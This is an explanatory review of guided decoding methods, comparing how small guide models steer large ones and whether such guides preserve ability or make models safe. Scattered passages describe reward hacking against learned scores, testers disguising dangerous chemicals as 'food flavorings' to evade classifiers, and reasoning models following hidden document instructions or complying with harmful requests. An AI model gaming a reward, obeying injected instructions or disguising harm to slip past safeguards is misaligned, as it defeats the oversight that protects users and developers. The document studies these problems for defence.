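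2. When the probability falls below this threshold, the small tuned model writes the next word.
3. The base model continues from there.
4. If the small model's own continuation would end the reply within 16 tokens, the program uses that continuation and stops.

The guide supplies a whole word because the large model can turn a fragment into a different word. When the guide supplied only the token "Sure", Llama 2 tended to complete it to "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

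The guides were 7 to 14 times smaller than the base models. Eleven of the tests had right answers and covered arithmetic, common sense, puzzles and general knowledge. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Tuned version of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
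| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The guide supplied about 10 percent of the tokens in most tests and about 5 percent with Gemma. Results improved greatly with a larger base model but hardly at all with a larger guide.

The best evidence that the base model supplied the content comes from pairing a newer base model with an older guide. Llama 2 7B Chat by itself solved 25.5 percent of the GSM8K problems and answered 40.9 percent of the MMLU questions correctly. When it guided Gemma 2 27B, the pair reached 65.3 percent on GSM8K and 67.0 percent on MMLU.

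Nudging also lowered some scores, mainly on knowledge questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 2 70B scored 78.3 percent alone and 75.9 percent with Nudging. Prompting the model with the three sample exchanges, without a guide, brought out more of its knowledge. It then scored 81.2 percent on ARC-Challenge and 63.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 57.4 percent on MMLU with Nudging. Nudging still had the better average over all eleven tests because the prompted model did badly on puzzles and some yes-or-no questions.

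Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with proxy-tuning on the same 200 problems from each test. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B solved 47.5 percent with Nudging and 42.5 percent with proxy-tuning, a much narrower gap than the two methods' separately published scores suggest. With Gemma, proxy-tuning was slightly ahead, at 78.5 percent to 76.5. Nudging's average over all the tests was 5 to 10 points higher, but more than half of its lead with Gemma came from one test, which involves joining the last letters of several words. The proxy-tuning runs considered only tokens in the top 100 of all three models, which may have lowered their scores.

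### When tuning teaches more than style

The premise about style fit Llama 3 less well. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.3 percent of the GSM8K problems by itself, but only 68.5 percent when it guided the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 82.8 percent. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's later training of Llama 3, which strengthened mathematics, programming and reasoning as well as style. On the harder MATH problems, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 percent, while the untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4 percent even with worked examples.

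This can't be the whole explanation for GSM8K, because Song and colleagues measured 82.2 percent for the same untuned Llama 3 70B when its prompt contained four worked problems. The prompts differed, but the large model clearly had the ability, and the inserted words didn't bring all of it out. On ARC-Challenge, Nudging lowered the large model's score from 89.6 to 84.3 percent.

Nothing in the method limits how much of a reply the guide can write. One test prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The untuned OLMo was uncertain at every token, so the 1-billion-parameter guide replaced it entirely and wrote, "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight." The guide was not up to the task either, since only three of the seven words start with Y.

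A guide can also specialize in reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the proxy-tuning formula with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length, checking its work and backtracking. This guide raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B, a model 21 times its size, on six mathematics, science and programming tests by 21.5 percent, for example from 40 to about 49. Training the guide further to correct the large model's errors increased the gain to 24.2 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported a 26 percent gain on four sets of competition problems.

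These gains show that a small guide need not damage performance on hard problems. But a guide that reasons well could raise the score by taking over, so the gains alone don't show which model solved the problems. Comparing the guided model's score with the guide's own score would distinguish the two cases, as in the test that paired Gemma with Llama 2.

### The same base model with different guides

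Gan and colleagues tested Nudging on newer models in *To Intervene or Not*. They used three small tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, to guide each of three untuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered arithmetic, knowledge, truthfulness and safety. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent for four of the nine pairs, from a sample of 100 problems. The last column gives the approximate share of tokens that came from the guide under Nudging.

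| Guide and base model | Base alone | Nudging | Nudging, capped at 15% | BlendIn | Tuned version of the base | Guide's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 | 87 | 22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 | 86 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 | 86 | 10 |

Changing the guide raised Llama's score from 27 to 59 percent. A guide from the same family did not always help, since the small Qwen model lowered the large Qwen model's results on all six benchmarks. Every pair in the table scored well below the tuned version of its base model. Some of that gap probably reflects skills the models learned in tuning, as with Llama 3 70B, so it does not directly measure lost ability.

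The correlation between frequent guidance and poor results was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, a set of safety prompts. However, each benchmark had only nine model pairs, and Qwen was the guide in three of them. Qwen guided Llama and Gemma between 22 and 34 percent of the time on all three tests. The correlation may therefore reflect one unsuitable guide as much as frequent guidance in general.

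Gan and colleagues also tested whether guides fail because they suggest words that are improbable under the base model. They counted how often the guide's token was among the base model's top 50 and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. With nine pairs, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the test would have missed a moderate effect.

### Does frequent guidance cause the loss?

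The difficulty of the problems can't explain the whole pattern. On the same GSM8K problems, the guide's share with Llama 3.1 8B was about 15 percent when the guide was Gemma and 22 percent when it was Qwen. Because only the base model's uncertainty triggers an insertion, the difference must come from the text each pair had already written. This supports the idea that poor suggestions lead to further uncertainty and more insertions.

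The cap, which blocks further guidance once its share exceeds 15 percent, lowered the score of every pair in the table, even the one whose average share was 10 percent. A weakness of this test is that the cap may have removed the most useful guidance and left little of the rest, because guidance matters most at the start of a reply. If the program counts from the first token, a single insertion among the first six tokens already exceeds the limit.

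Two other experiments held the amount of guidance fixed and varied its quality. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* introduces TUSA, which lets a guide with 4 million parameters accept or reject the base model's tokens at selected positions. On three sets of safety prompts, this improved the margin of wins over losses by 6.0 to 12.2 percentage points compared with the same amount of guidance at random positions. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, different reward-based guides steered every token of Qwen3 1.7B on general instructions. A separate reward model scored the unsteered replies 1.81 on average. One guide raised the average to 4.47, and another, ARGS, lowered it to −9.57. These scores measure preference, not ability, but they show that equal amounts of guidance can have opposite effects.

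Frequent intervention is therefore best treated as a warning sign. Gan and colleagues call it a symptom rather than the cause, and they suggest measuring it on a small sample before running full tests. A cleaner experiment would insert words from a good guide and a bad guide at the same positions in the same replies to show how much damage each bad word does.

### What averaging adds

On the samples of 100, BlendIn, which averages the two models' probabilities, scored up to 4 points higher than Nudging on GSM8K and up to 5 points higher on TruthfulQA. The largest reported gain, 50 percent, was a rise from 10 to 15 correct replies out of 100 on XSTest.

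These gains mostly disappeared on the full test sets. For the three pairs that Gan and colleagues tested in full, BlendIn and Nudging had identical GSM8K scores of 29, 50 and 59 percent. The largest improvement on the other two tests was from 52 to 54 percent, well within the margin of error.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. With Llama guiding Gemma, Nudging scored 10 percent on the XSTest sample and 90 percent on the full set. Random sampling cannot produce a difference that large, so the scoring or the set-up must have changed. With Qwen guiding Llama, BlendIn scored 12 percent on the full GSM8K set in a test of its settings but 29 percent in the main comparison, with the same default settings. Raising the uncertainty threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 gave 32 percent. The evidence for averaging is thin, and its effect is small compared with choosing a suitable guide.

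A stricter filter lowered Nudging's score on GSM8K from 58 to 45 percent for the Llama pair and from 66 to 41 percent for the Gemma pair. It accepted the guide's word only if the word was among the base model's most likely tokens and the guide's top probability was higher than the base model's. The two conditions were applied together, so the result doesn't show which one rejected the useful words.

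### Preference and utility on one scale

An accuracy score can fall because the steered model has lost its competence or because it now favours a different kind of answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate these effects. For each prompt they take two matched replies, one with the wanted attribute and one with its opposite, and compute the probabilities P⁺ and P⁻ that the steered model gives them:

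preference = log (P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = log [(P⁺ + P⁻) / (1 − P⁺ − P⁻)]

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the attribute. Utility measures how much probability it still gives to sensible replies, with or without the attribute. Suppose a prompt asks for a restaurant review, and the base model gives a favourable review a probability of 0.03 and a matching hostile one 0.01. (Real replies have far smaller probabilities.) Preference is 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.016 and 0.0002, preference rises to 4.4, but utility falls to −4.1. The model now strongly favours praise, but more of its probability goes to other texts, possibly including nonsense.

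Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B while varying the steering strength. They steered the models in three ways: changing the weights of one part of the network, adding small weight matrices known as LoRA, and adding vectors to the activations. All three gave similar curves. Preference changed roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

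The proposed explanation is that ordinary text produces activations near a limited region, or manifold, of all possible activations, and that strong steering pushes them so far from it that the later layers can no longer decode them reliably. A formula based on this idea fits the measured curves closely, with R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. But the utility formula has eight adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

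The measure counts a correct reply in different words as lost utility. The tests covered personality traits, power-seeking and various concepts, but not arithmetic or factual recall. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they left complex reasoning largely unexplored.

The geometric account should apply to PPLM, which moves the activations directly, but it doesn't apply to FUDGE, DExperts or Nudging, which act after the base model has computed its probabilities. With these three methods, the base model's activations for any prefix are the same as they would be without steering, so they can become unusual only if the text does.

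The two definitions still apply to such guides, but utility need not fall. Suppose half of the base model's replies have the attribute, and a correct attribute model scores the favourable review at 0.9 and the hostile one at 0.1. Bayes' rule changes their probabilities to 0.054 and 0.002. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.3. Utility also rises, from −3.2 to −2.8, because the two reviews together gain probability from other replies that lack the attribute. An inaccurate guide or a high exponent could still lower utility by promoting broken text. The trade-off that Xu and colleagues found is a reason to measure utility for output-level guides, but it doesn't show that their utility must fall.

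### Letting the small model write only the opening

Song and colleagues' Weak-to-Strong Decoding uses the small model only for the start of the reply, and the large model then continues without guidance. In a preliminary test with more than 700 prompts, untuned large models assigned only moderate probability to good 100-token openings, but they wrote better replies when given them. The large models seemed able to continue a good reply but unlikely to begin one.

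The small model, Pilot-3B, drafts a reply, and the large model computes the probability it would have given each token. Once the geometric mean of these probabilities over six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8, the program discards the rest of the draft and the large model finishes the reply. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, this method raised the length-adjusted win rate of the untuned Llama 3 70B from 2.5 to 20.1 percent.

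Song and colleagues then tested arithmetic with GSM8K and programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. The figures are percentages of correct solutions:

| Base model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, guided | HumanEval, alone | HumanEval, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

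The programming gains are between two and five tasks, so a cautious reading is that guidance did not reduce programming ability. The comparison is fairer than most because the base models' prompts included arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and the models were already performing well.

Another test paired a base model with a stronger guide. Gemma 2 2B alone solved 33.6 percent of the arithmetic problems, its guide Pilot-3B solved 77.3 percent, and the two together solved 39.1 percent. The combined score would have been much higher if the guide had taken over. On GSM8K, the switch came early in most replies and left the solution to Gemma.

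Weak-to-Strong Decoding probably avoids damaging the large model's ability because it stops interfering once the reply is under way. Song and colleagues credit the unchanged weights, but that can't be enough, because ARGS leaves the weights unchanged too. In the same experiments, ARGS lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 5.25 to 2.22. ARGS adds a reward model's score to each candidate token at every step, using a model that normally judges complete replies.

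How much the small model writes depends on the task and the settings. When the conditions for the switch were stricter, it wrote more of the text and preference scores improved, while arithmetic scores hardly changed. Its draft could be up to 512 tokens long, which was also the maximum length of the whole reply on several tests. One of these was TruthfulQA, where the share of true and informative answers rose from 48.7 to 87.9 percent for Llama 3 70B. Some of that gain may come from replies that Pilot-3B wrote almost entirely.

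### What each remedy leaves to the base model

| Remedy | What the base model still decides | Result on tests of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Guide only at uncertain steps (Nudging) | Every token it is confident about, usually some 90 percent of the text | Matched the large tuned model with Llama 2, fell below the small guide on arithmetic with Llama 3 |
| Average at those steps (BlendIn) | The same tokens, and part of each uncertain choice | Same full GSM8K scores as Nudging |
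| Hand over after the opening (Weak-to-Strong Decoding) | Everything after the switch | No loss on GSM8K or HumanEval |
| Restrict the guide to plausible tokens (DExperts, FUDGE) | Which tokens are available at each step | Not tested separately from the rest of the method |

Guiding only the opening and then letting the large model continue alone has best preserved its ability in experiments, but this suits only attributes that an opening can establish. A helpful tone or a step-by-step format tends to continue once it has begun, whereas a good opening can't guarantee that the rest of the text will keep to simple vocabulary or avoid insults.

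Guidance at a few steps can continue throughout the reply. Its weakness is that Nudging can't distinguish between two causes of uncertainty in the base model, because both lower the top token's probability. The base model may be uncertain because many phrasings would do, in which case a small model can choose one without losing content. It may also be uncertain because the problem is hard, and then the small model will usually have less of the knowledge needed.

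TUSA's 4-million-parameter guide was nearly undecided about whether to accept or reject most tokens, so TUSA multiplies the guide's certainty by a measure of the token's rarity and intervenes only when the product is high compared with recent tokens. This skipped about half of the interventions, and the replies had a better balance of wins over losses than with guidance at every token.

Restricting the guide to plausible tokens at every step stops it from introducing words that the base model gives very low probability. PPLM's KL penalty and its averaging with the unsteered probabilities have a similar but softer effect. None of these methods prevents a guide from choosing the wrong number in a calculation when two numbers are plausible. Combining the restriction with an early handover would address both problems for some attributes, but it would weaken control later in the text.

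### Attribute classifiers on current models

Most of these ability tests use small language models as guides. There is much less evidence on classifiers and reward models, except for value functions that learn to predict correct answers. Those value functions raised the mathematics scores of Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their training rewarded correct answers, which is also what the tests measured. Training a guide to reward politeness does not similarly encourage correct calculations.

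*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* lists results under "general capabilities" and concludes that TUSA preserves reasoning. These results are a 7-billion-parameter judge's preference scores on general instructions and don't include a count of correct solutions. On average, TUSA's wins minus losses were about 5 points better than those of guidance at every token. The base models were Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

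*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* has the same gap. Its guides include a 4-billion-parameter value function that steers Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The best results came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. When the guide steered every token, stronger steering could lower the scores on general instructions. But a reward model graded all the answers, even those to TruthfulQA, so a persuasive falsehood could have scored well.

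FUDGE's test with a 72-billion-parameter model measured whether learners understood the Japanese replies, and GeDi's tests with Llama 3 measured reading level, politeness and toxicity. To measure how such guides affect ability, an experimenter could steer a current model toward politeness while it solves GSM8K problems, increase the steering strength in steps, and count the correct answers, with polite unsteered replies as the baseline. The same design would work for factual recall, with questions that require a name or a date instead of multiple-choice questions.

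## Can a small guide make a more capable model safe?

If a small guide determines the content, the combination is hardly more capable than the guide alone. If the content is left to the base model instead, safety depends on which harms the guide can detect, and a small model may not be able to interpret a much more capable model's text.

A guide can control only part of a text, although the first half of the dilemma assumes that it must control all or none. Models guided through Nudging or proxy-tuning often scored well above their guides. A safety guide can interfere even less, because most replies to ordinary requests are harmless, and a guide that gives every safe continuation the same score leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

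Suppose 10 percent of a model's replies are harmful, and the guide recognises nine tenths of these but scores the rest as perfectly safe. Removing the harmful replies it recognises leaves 91 out of every 100 replies, one of which is harmful. The harmful share falls from 10 to 1.1 percent, but more steering strength cannot lower it further, because the remaining harmful replies already have the highest possible score.

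How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Recognising an insult is much easier than writing a good essay, so a small classifier can keep a large model polite. Spotting a hidden security hole in a program may take nearly as much skill as writing the program. Attackers can also disguise the harm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, on safeguards for its Claude models, describes testers who got a model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". A classifier that read only the reply could miss this, while one that read the request and the reply together cut successful attacks by more than half. Disguises can also make the model less capable. Some attack methods lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent.

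A small guide that reads the base model's activations, as PPLM's classifier did, can use whatever the large model represents about its own output, so it doesn't have to work from the text alone. It still has to learn from labelled examples, so the people or models that supply the labels must be able to recognise the harm.

### What detoxification removed

Toxic language was an early test of guides as a safety measure, and two studies from 2021 found side effects that the usual scores had not shown. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering finished outputs, and steering with PPLM. For output filtering, the model generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a classifier rated almost certainly harmless. The table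 gives the percentage of prompts for which Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44 | 87 |
| Strictest training filter | 17 | 41 |
| PPLM | 25 | 76 |
| Output filter | 5 | 31 |
| All three | 1 | 8 |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after the strongest interventions, they judged most continuations with a toxicity score above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further could therefore have removed harmless text without making the output less toxic.

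The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text about minority groups. Before filtering, its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) was almost the same for sentences about male and female actors, at 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised it more for the sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than in White-Aligned English.

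A filter that acts on outputs can do this kind of damage while barely raising the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if every text passes the filter with probability at least ε, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. A filter that discarded nine in ten texts about actresses would add no more than 0.023 per token to the loss on a 100-token text, yet the model would write about actresses only about a tenth as often.

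Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested guides directly, with GPT-2 Medium as the base model. PPLM increased perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-Aligned English and 4.3 for those mentioning minority identities. Without steering, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength ω increased. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexities were nearly infinite, so the main comparison used 0.3.

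Perplexity on existing tweets is a harsh test because suppressing a single word can raise it enormously. But human raters found a similar pattern in newly generated text. They judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than plain GPT-2's only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who did not know the dialect often mislabeled it as toxic. Words for minority groups are also common in the toxic examples, because many toxic comments target these groups. GeDi's comparison of two labels does not cancel these associations, so the guide steered the base model away from a dialect and subjects it could otherwise handle.

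A small test on a newer model showed little loss of general knowledge. In a bachelor's thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) used a toxicity classifier to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward individual users' tolerance for insults, profanity and four other categories. The gap between the replies' toxicity scores and the users' targets shrank by 15 to 21 percent, while accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions stayed within 0.7 points of the unguided model's. However, the MMLU answers were single letters, so the classifier had almost nothing to penalise. One version penalised a token only if the text's toxicity exceeded the user's usual limit, and it could change the output for only about 13 percent of prompts.

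### Pushing too hard on a learned score

A guide's score is an estimate, so steering toward high scores favours texts that the guide overrates as well as good ones. Beyond a certain steering strength, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of n replies and let the large one judge the result. Its score, which counts as the true score here, followed

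R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the base model, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors erode it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is lost at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

Gao and colleagues also used the same 12-million-parameter reward model with base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the predicted and true scores was nearly the same. The more capable base model therefore did not exploit the reward model's errors any faster. They tested only two sizes, both small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

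In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive a rule for when to stop. If the steered distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(λ · u(x)), where u is the guide's score and λ the steering strength, the average true quality r changes with λ at the rate

dE[r]/dλ = Cov(r, u)

The covariance is taken over texts from the steered model. It is positive when texts with higher scores tend to be better, and increasing the steering strength helps until the covariance falls to zero.

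Khalaf and colleagues applied the rule when choosing among finished replies from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one simulation, the scorer was wrong only about the replies it rated in the top 5 percent. Once there were around 50 replies to choose from, setting the strength by this rule gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the top-scoring reply. In tests with trained scorers of 44 million parameters, the true reward sometimes rose and then fell, and tuning the strength avoided the fall. The rule requires true scores for a sample of replies, so a developer needs a better judge than the guide at least once.

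Newer work connects the safe amount of steering to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show for a simplified model that the possible gain in true reward is at most about

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further divergence cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 3.3 bits.

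The experiments used scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M. This held both for picking the highest-scoring reply and for weighting replies by the exponential of their scores, which gives the distribution that reward-guided decoding aims for. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

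All three studies scored finished replies. A token-level guide scores unfinished text at every step, and small errors can add up, so the safe guidance strength could be lower than these results suggest. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) analyses a related problem in image generators and other diffusion models, where strong guidance raises the reward but makes the outputs less realistic. For simple distributions, it proves that much of this loss of realism comes from estimating the guidance from a limited number of samples.

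### Blocking tokens only when the risk is high

Value-filtered decoding tries to limit both unnecessary changes and the effect of errors in the guide's score. Einbinder and colleagues generate each token as follows:

1. The base model draws a candidate token.
2. A small classifier reads the base model's activations and estimates V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe.
3. If V is at least a threshold c, the program accepts the candidate. Otherwise it tries another.
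4. If every candidate in a batch fails, the program takes the one with the highest V.

If V is exact and some token always passes the filter, the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model on every prompt, and every prefix it reaches has at least a probability c of a safe ending. The method also limits how often it interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt on which the base model is safe with probability p, the share of safe replies it disrupts is at most

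c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8 percent. It rises to 43 percent if the base model is safe only half the time. The guarantee offers much less protection against harm. A threshold of 0.3 ensures only a 30 percent chance of a safe ending, which adds nothing for a model that is already safe 90 percent of the time.

In practice V is an estimate, so none of these results holds automatically. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on unnecessary interventions by using a separate set of safe replies to choose c, but this does not restore the safety guarantees.

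The tests used small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The table gives the percentage of replies judged harmless on three sets of prompts. The last column shows results with added random noise whose standard deviation was twice that of the value estimates.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Value filter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
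| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

The comparison with Controlled Decoding used a low strength of 0.2, at which a safety score between 0 and 1 can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most 22 percent. The results with noise are also hard to interpret, because the filter may be robust or part of the gain may come from something other than accurate scores. A run with random scores alone would help distinguish these explanations.

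Across a range of settings, the filtered replies stayed closer to the base model's replies than those of the competing methods, and they were about as helpful or slightly more so. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the training data and judged the results, so the tests could not reveal any harm that this model fails to detect. The tests also did not measure whether the base models kept their skill at mathematics or programming.

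### When the harm lies in a plan

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a harmless-looking step can be part of a harmful plan. For instance, checking who can open a file could be part of routine maintenance or a break-in. A guide that scores only the words so far has little evidence of which plan the model is following. A guide that predicts the outcome could detect a harmful plan early if its predictions are accurate enough.

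In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours included complying with harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document and siding with users who were in the wrong. When a model answered each prompt ten times, the outcome varied for between 23 and 88 percent of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour.

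To find where the outcome was decided, Kortukov and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In one case, the model complied 70 percent of the time after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent after one beginning "Alright, so I need to", although neither opening contains a decision to comply or refuse.

They then trained linear classifiers to predict these probabilities from the model's activations. The classifiers identified the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 percent accuracy. Classifiers trained only on activations from final answers, which show whether the behaviour has already occurred, were much worse at predicting the behaviour during the reasoning.

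Steering with these predictions works like blockwise control. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, and the program keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. This produced better quality than fixed steering vectors for two of the three models tested this way. For the third, it changed two behaviours that the vectors could not and did about as well as the vectors on the other four.

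The tests covered simple choices, such as whether to comply, and none involved a harmful plan spread over many innocent-looking steps. An accuracy of 64 percent would be far too low for a safety measure that has to stop rare but serious harm. The program also always picks the sentence with the best prediction, so it will sometimes pick one that the classifier misjudged.

### Guides, safety training and classifiers in 2026

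Guided decoding cannot secure a model whose weights are public, because anyone running the model can switch the guide off or use the same arithmetic to steer toward harm. It remains an active research topic, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats classifier-guided decoding as a separate category, with PPLM and Reward-Augmented Decoding among its examples.

Anthropic's documents describe a different use of small classifiers. The company trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 86 to 4.4 percent but increased computation by 23.7 percent. In the newer system, a linear classifier reads Claude's activations and screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the linear classifier's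 score with a larger classifier's.

Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1 percent to the computation and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across many kinds of request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that the linear classifier alone was nearly as hard to fool as small separate classifiers. This classifier resembles PPLM's but detects harm instead of steering the text. Anthropic lists building classifier signals into text generation as future research.

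Anthropic accepts a loss of capability on a small share of requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to its launch announcement, when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. More than 95 percent of sessions involve no such switch. Some harmless requests are also switched, because Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and sends most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

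At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards that could steer the model itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's technical report on the model, called a system card, which lists steering vectors, prompt changes and fine-tuning a small part of the model as ways to make Fable less effective at helping to develop competing AI models. Users would not have been told. Interconnects objected to this secrecy, and within days Anthropic switched to a classifier for these requests too. Anthropic's revised system card confirms that these safeguards are now the same kind as Fable 5's others. The later Fable 5.1 has safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges, according to Anthropic, but allows some searches for software vulnerabilities.
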